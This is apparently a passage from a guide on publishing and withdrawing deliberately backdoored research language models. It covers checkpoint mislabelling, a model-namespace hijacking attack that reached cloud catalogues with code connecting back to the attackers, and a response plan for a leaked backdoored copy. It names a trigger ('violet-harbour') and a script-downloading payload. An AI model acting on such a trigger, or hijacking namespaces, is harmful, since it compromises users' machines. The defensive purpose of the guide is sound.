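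Errors in a release can last for years even when nobody wants them to. EleutherAI made the Pythia models so researchers could study training, and published checkpoints from many stages of it. Li found five successive sets of repositories for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The standard version was faulty in the last three. One set contained the same finished model under every checkpoint's name. In the newest set, some files labelled as the standard model came from the version trained on deduplicated data, meaning text without repeated documents.

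Li described these faults in February 2026, about three years after the paper that introduced Pythia, and noted that EleutherAI was fixing them. Xun caught the problem in *Lagged Coupling* (2026) because the experiment required every checkpoint to have a different hash. Checking the file sizes or loading the model would not have revealed it.

The case shows that a labelling error can persist from one repository to the next. Anyone who downloaded the faulty files still has them after the repair. The five sets were successive repositories for one model, not copies uploaded by strangers, so the case doesn't show how quickly a correction reaches other people's copies.

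The same mistake would be worse in a set of clean and backdoored models. If two files were swapped, researchers would have a backdoored model labelled as the clean baseline, and someone might consider it safe to use. The publisher should download every file after uploading it, compare the hashes, and test each model with the trigger.

### Why the account should stay open

Withdrawing a model by deleting the team's whole Hugging Face account is dangerous. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that anyone could register a deleted account's name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Programs that loaded the old model by name would then get the replacement.

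Two commercial catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, still offered models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each test, Saraf and Balassiano registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

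Google now checks daily for models without an owner and prevents customers from deploying them, after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025. In September 2025, they wrote that the risk remained for anyone who loads models by name alone.

Moving a model to another account can create the same risk later. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so requests to the old name still work. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model. This could easily happen when a student moves a model to a laboratory's account, graduates, and closes their old account.

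The danger is similar to that of a payload address that gets a new owner, except that the attacker can replace the whole model. A research backdoor disguises such an attack particularly well because people have already read that the model behaves strangely, so they may blame the documented backdoor for anything odd the replacement does.

The publisher should keep the old account open, even if it contains only a notice. Users can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of a model, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend, or by keeping their own copy. If the model is backdoored, however, a program that always loads an old version will never receive a warning that the publisher later adds to the configuration file.

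### If the model appears in a commercial catalogue

Suppose the team behind Design B finds an unlabelled copy in a provider's catalogue, with tool calling switched on. It could follow this plan:

1. **Save the evidence.** Record the listing's address, the date, the uploader's name and any warning on the page. Download the copy if possible, and compare its hashes and weights with the original's.

2. **Confirm the backdoor.** Send the trigger through an ordinary customer account, with no tools connected. At the 35.3% success rate that Featherless gave for qwen3-4b-curl-script, ten independent attempts would miss a working backdoor about 1% of the time. Use several different prompts, because some are much more likely than others to produce the payload. Do not test another company's live product without permission.

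3. **Tell the provider the same day.** Ask it to suspend the model, or at least to switch off tool calling and add a warning. A provider that doesn't store prompts may still know from its billing records which customers used the model, and can write to them. The message could read:

> Your catalogue lists a copy of our research model, which contains a deliberate backdoor. The listing has no warning. A file path containing "violet-harbour" can make the model produce a command that downloads and runs a script. The download address in our original cannot work, but somebody may have changed it in this copy. Please suspend the model and notify customers who have used it. We have attached our test results and the original files' hashes.

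4. **Contact the uploader and the hub.** Ask the uploader to restore the warning. If nobody replies within a few days, report the copy to the hub. Do this at once if the copy's payload has changed or the uploader presents it as clean.

5. **Help affected customers.** They should stop using the model and search their records for the payload as well as the trigger, since other inputs may have activated it. If the payload were insecure code, they would have to review everything the model had written. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on the code examples from Anthropic's sleeper agents, the models wrote vulnerable code in about 41% to 70% of tests that gave no year.

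6. **Update the original page.** Name the copy, give the date and say what customers should do. Leave the notice up after the provider has removed the listing, because some people will discover the problem later.

7. **Check again after a week and after a month.** The provider may have added the model automatically, and could add it again from another copy. If that happens, ask the provider to block the model's hashes and search for altered versions, and consider putting the original behind an access form.
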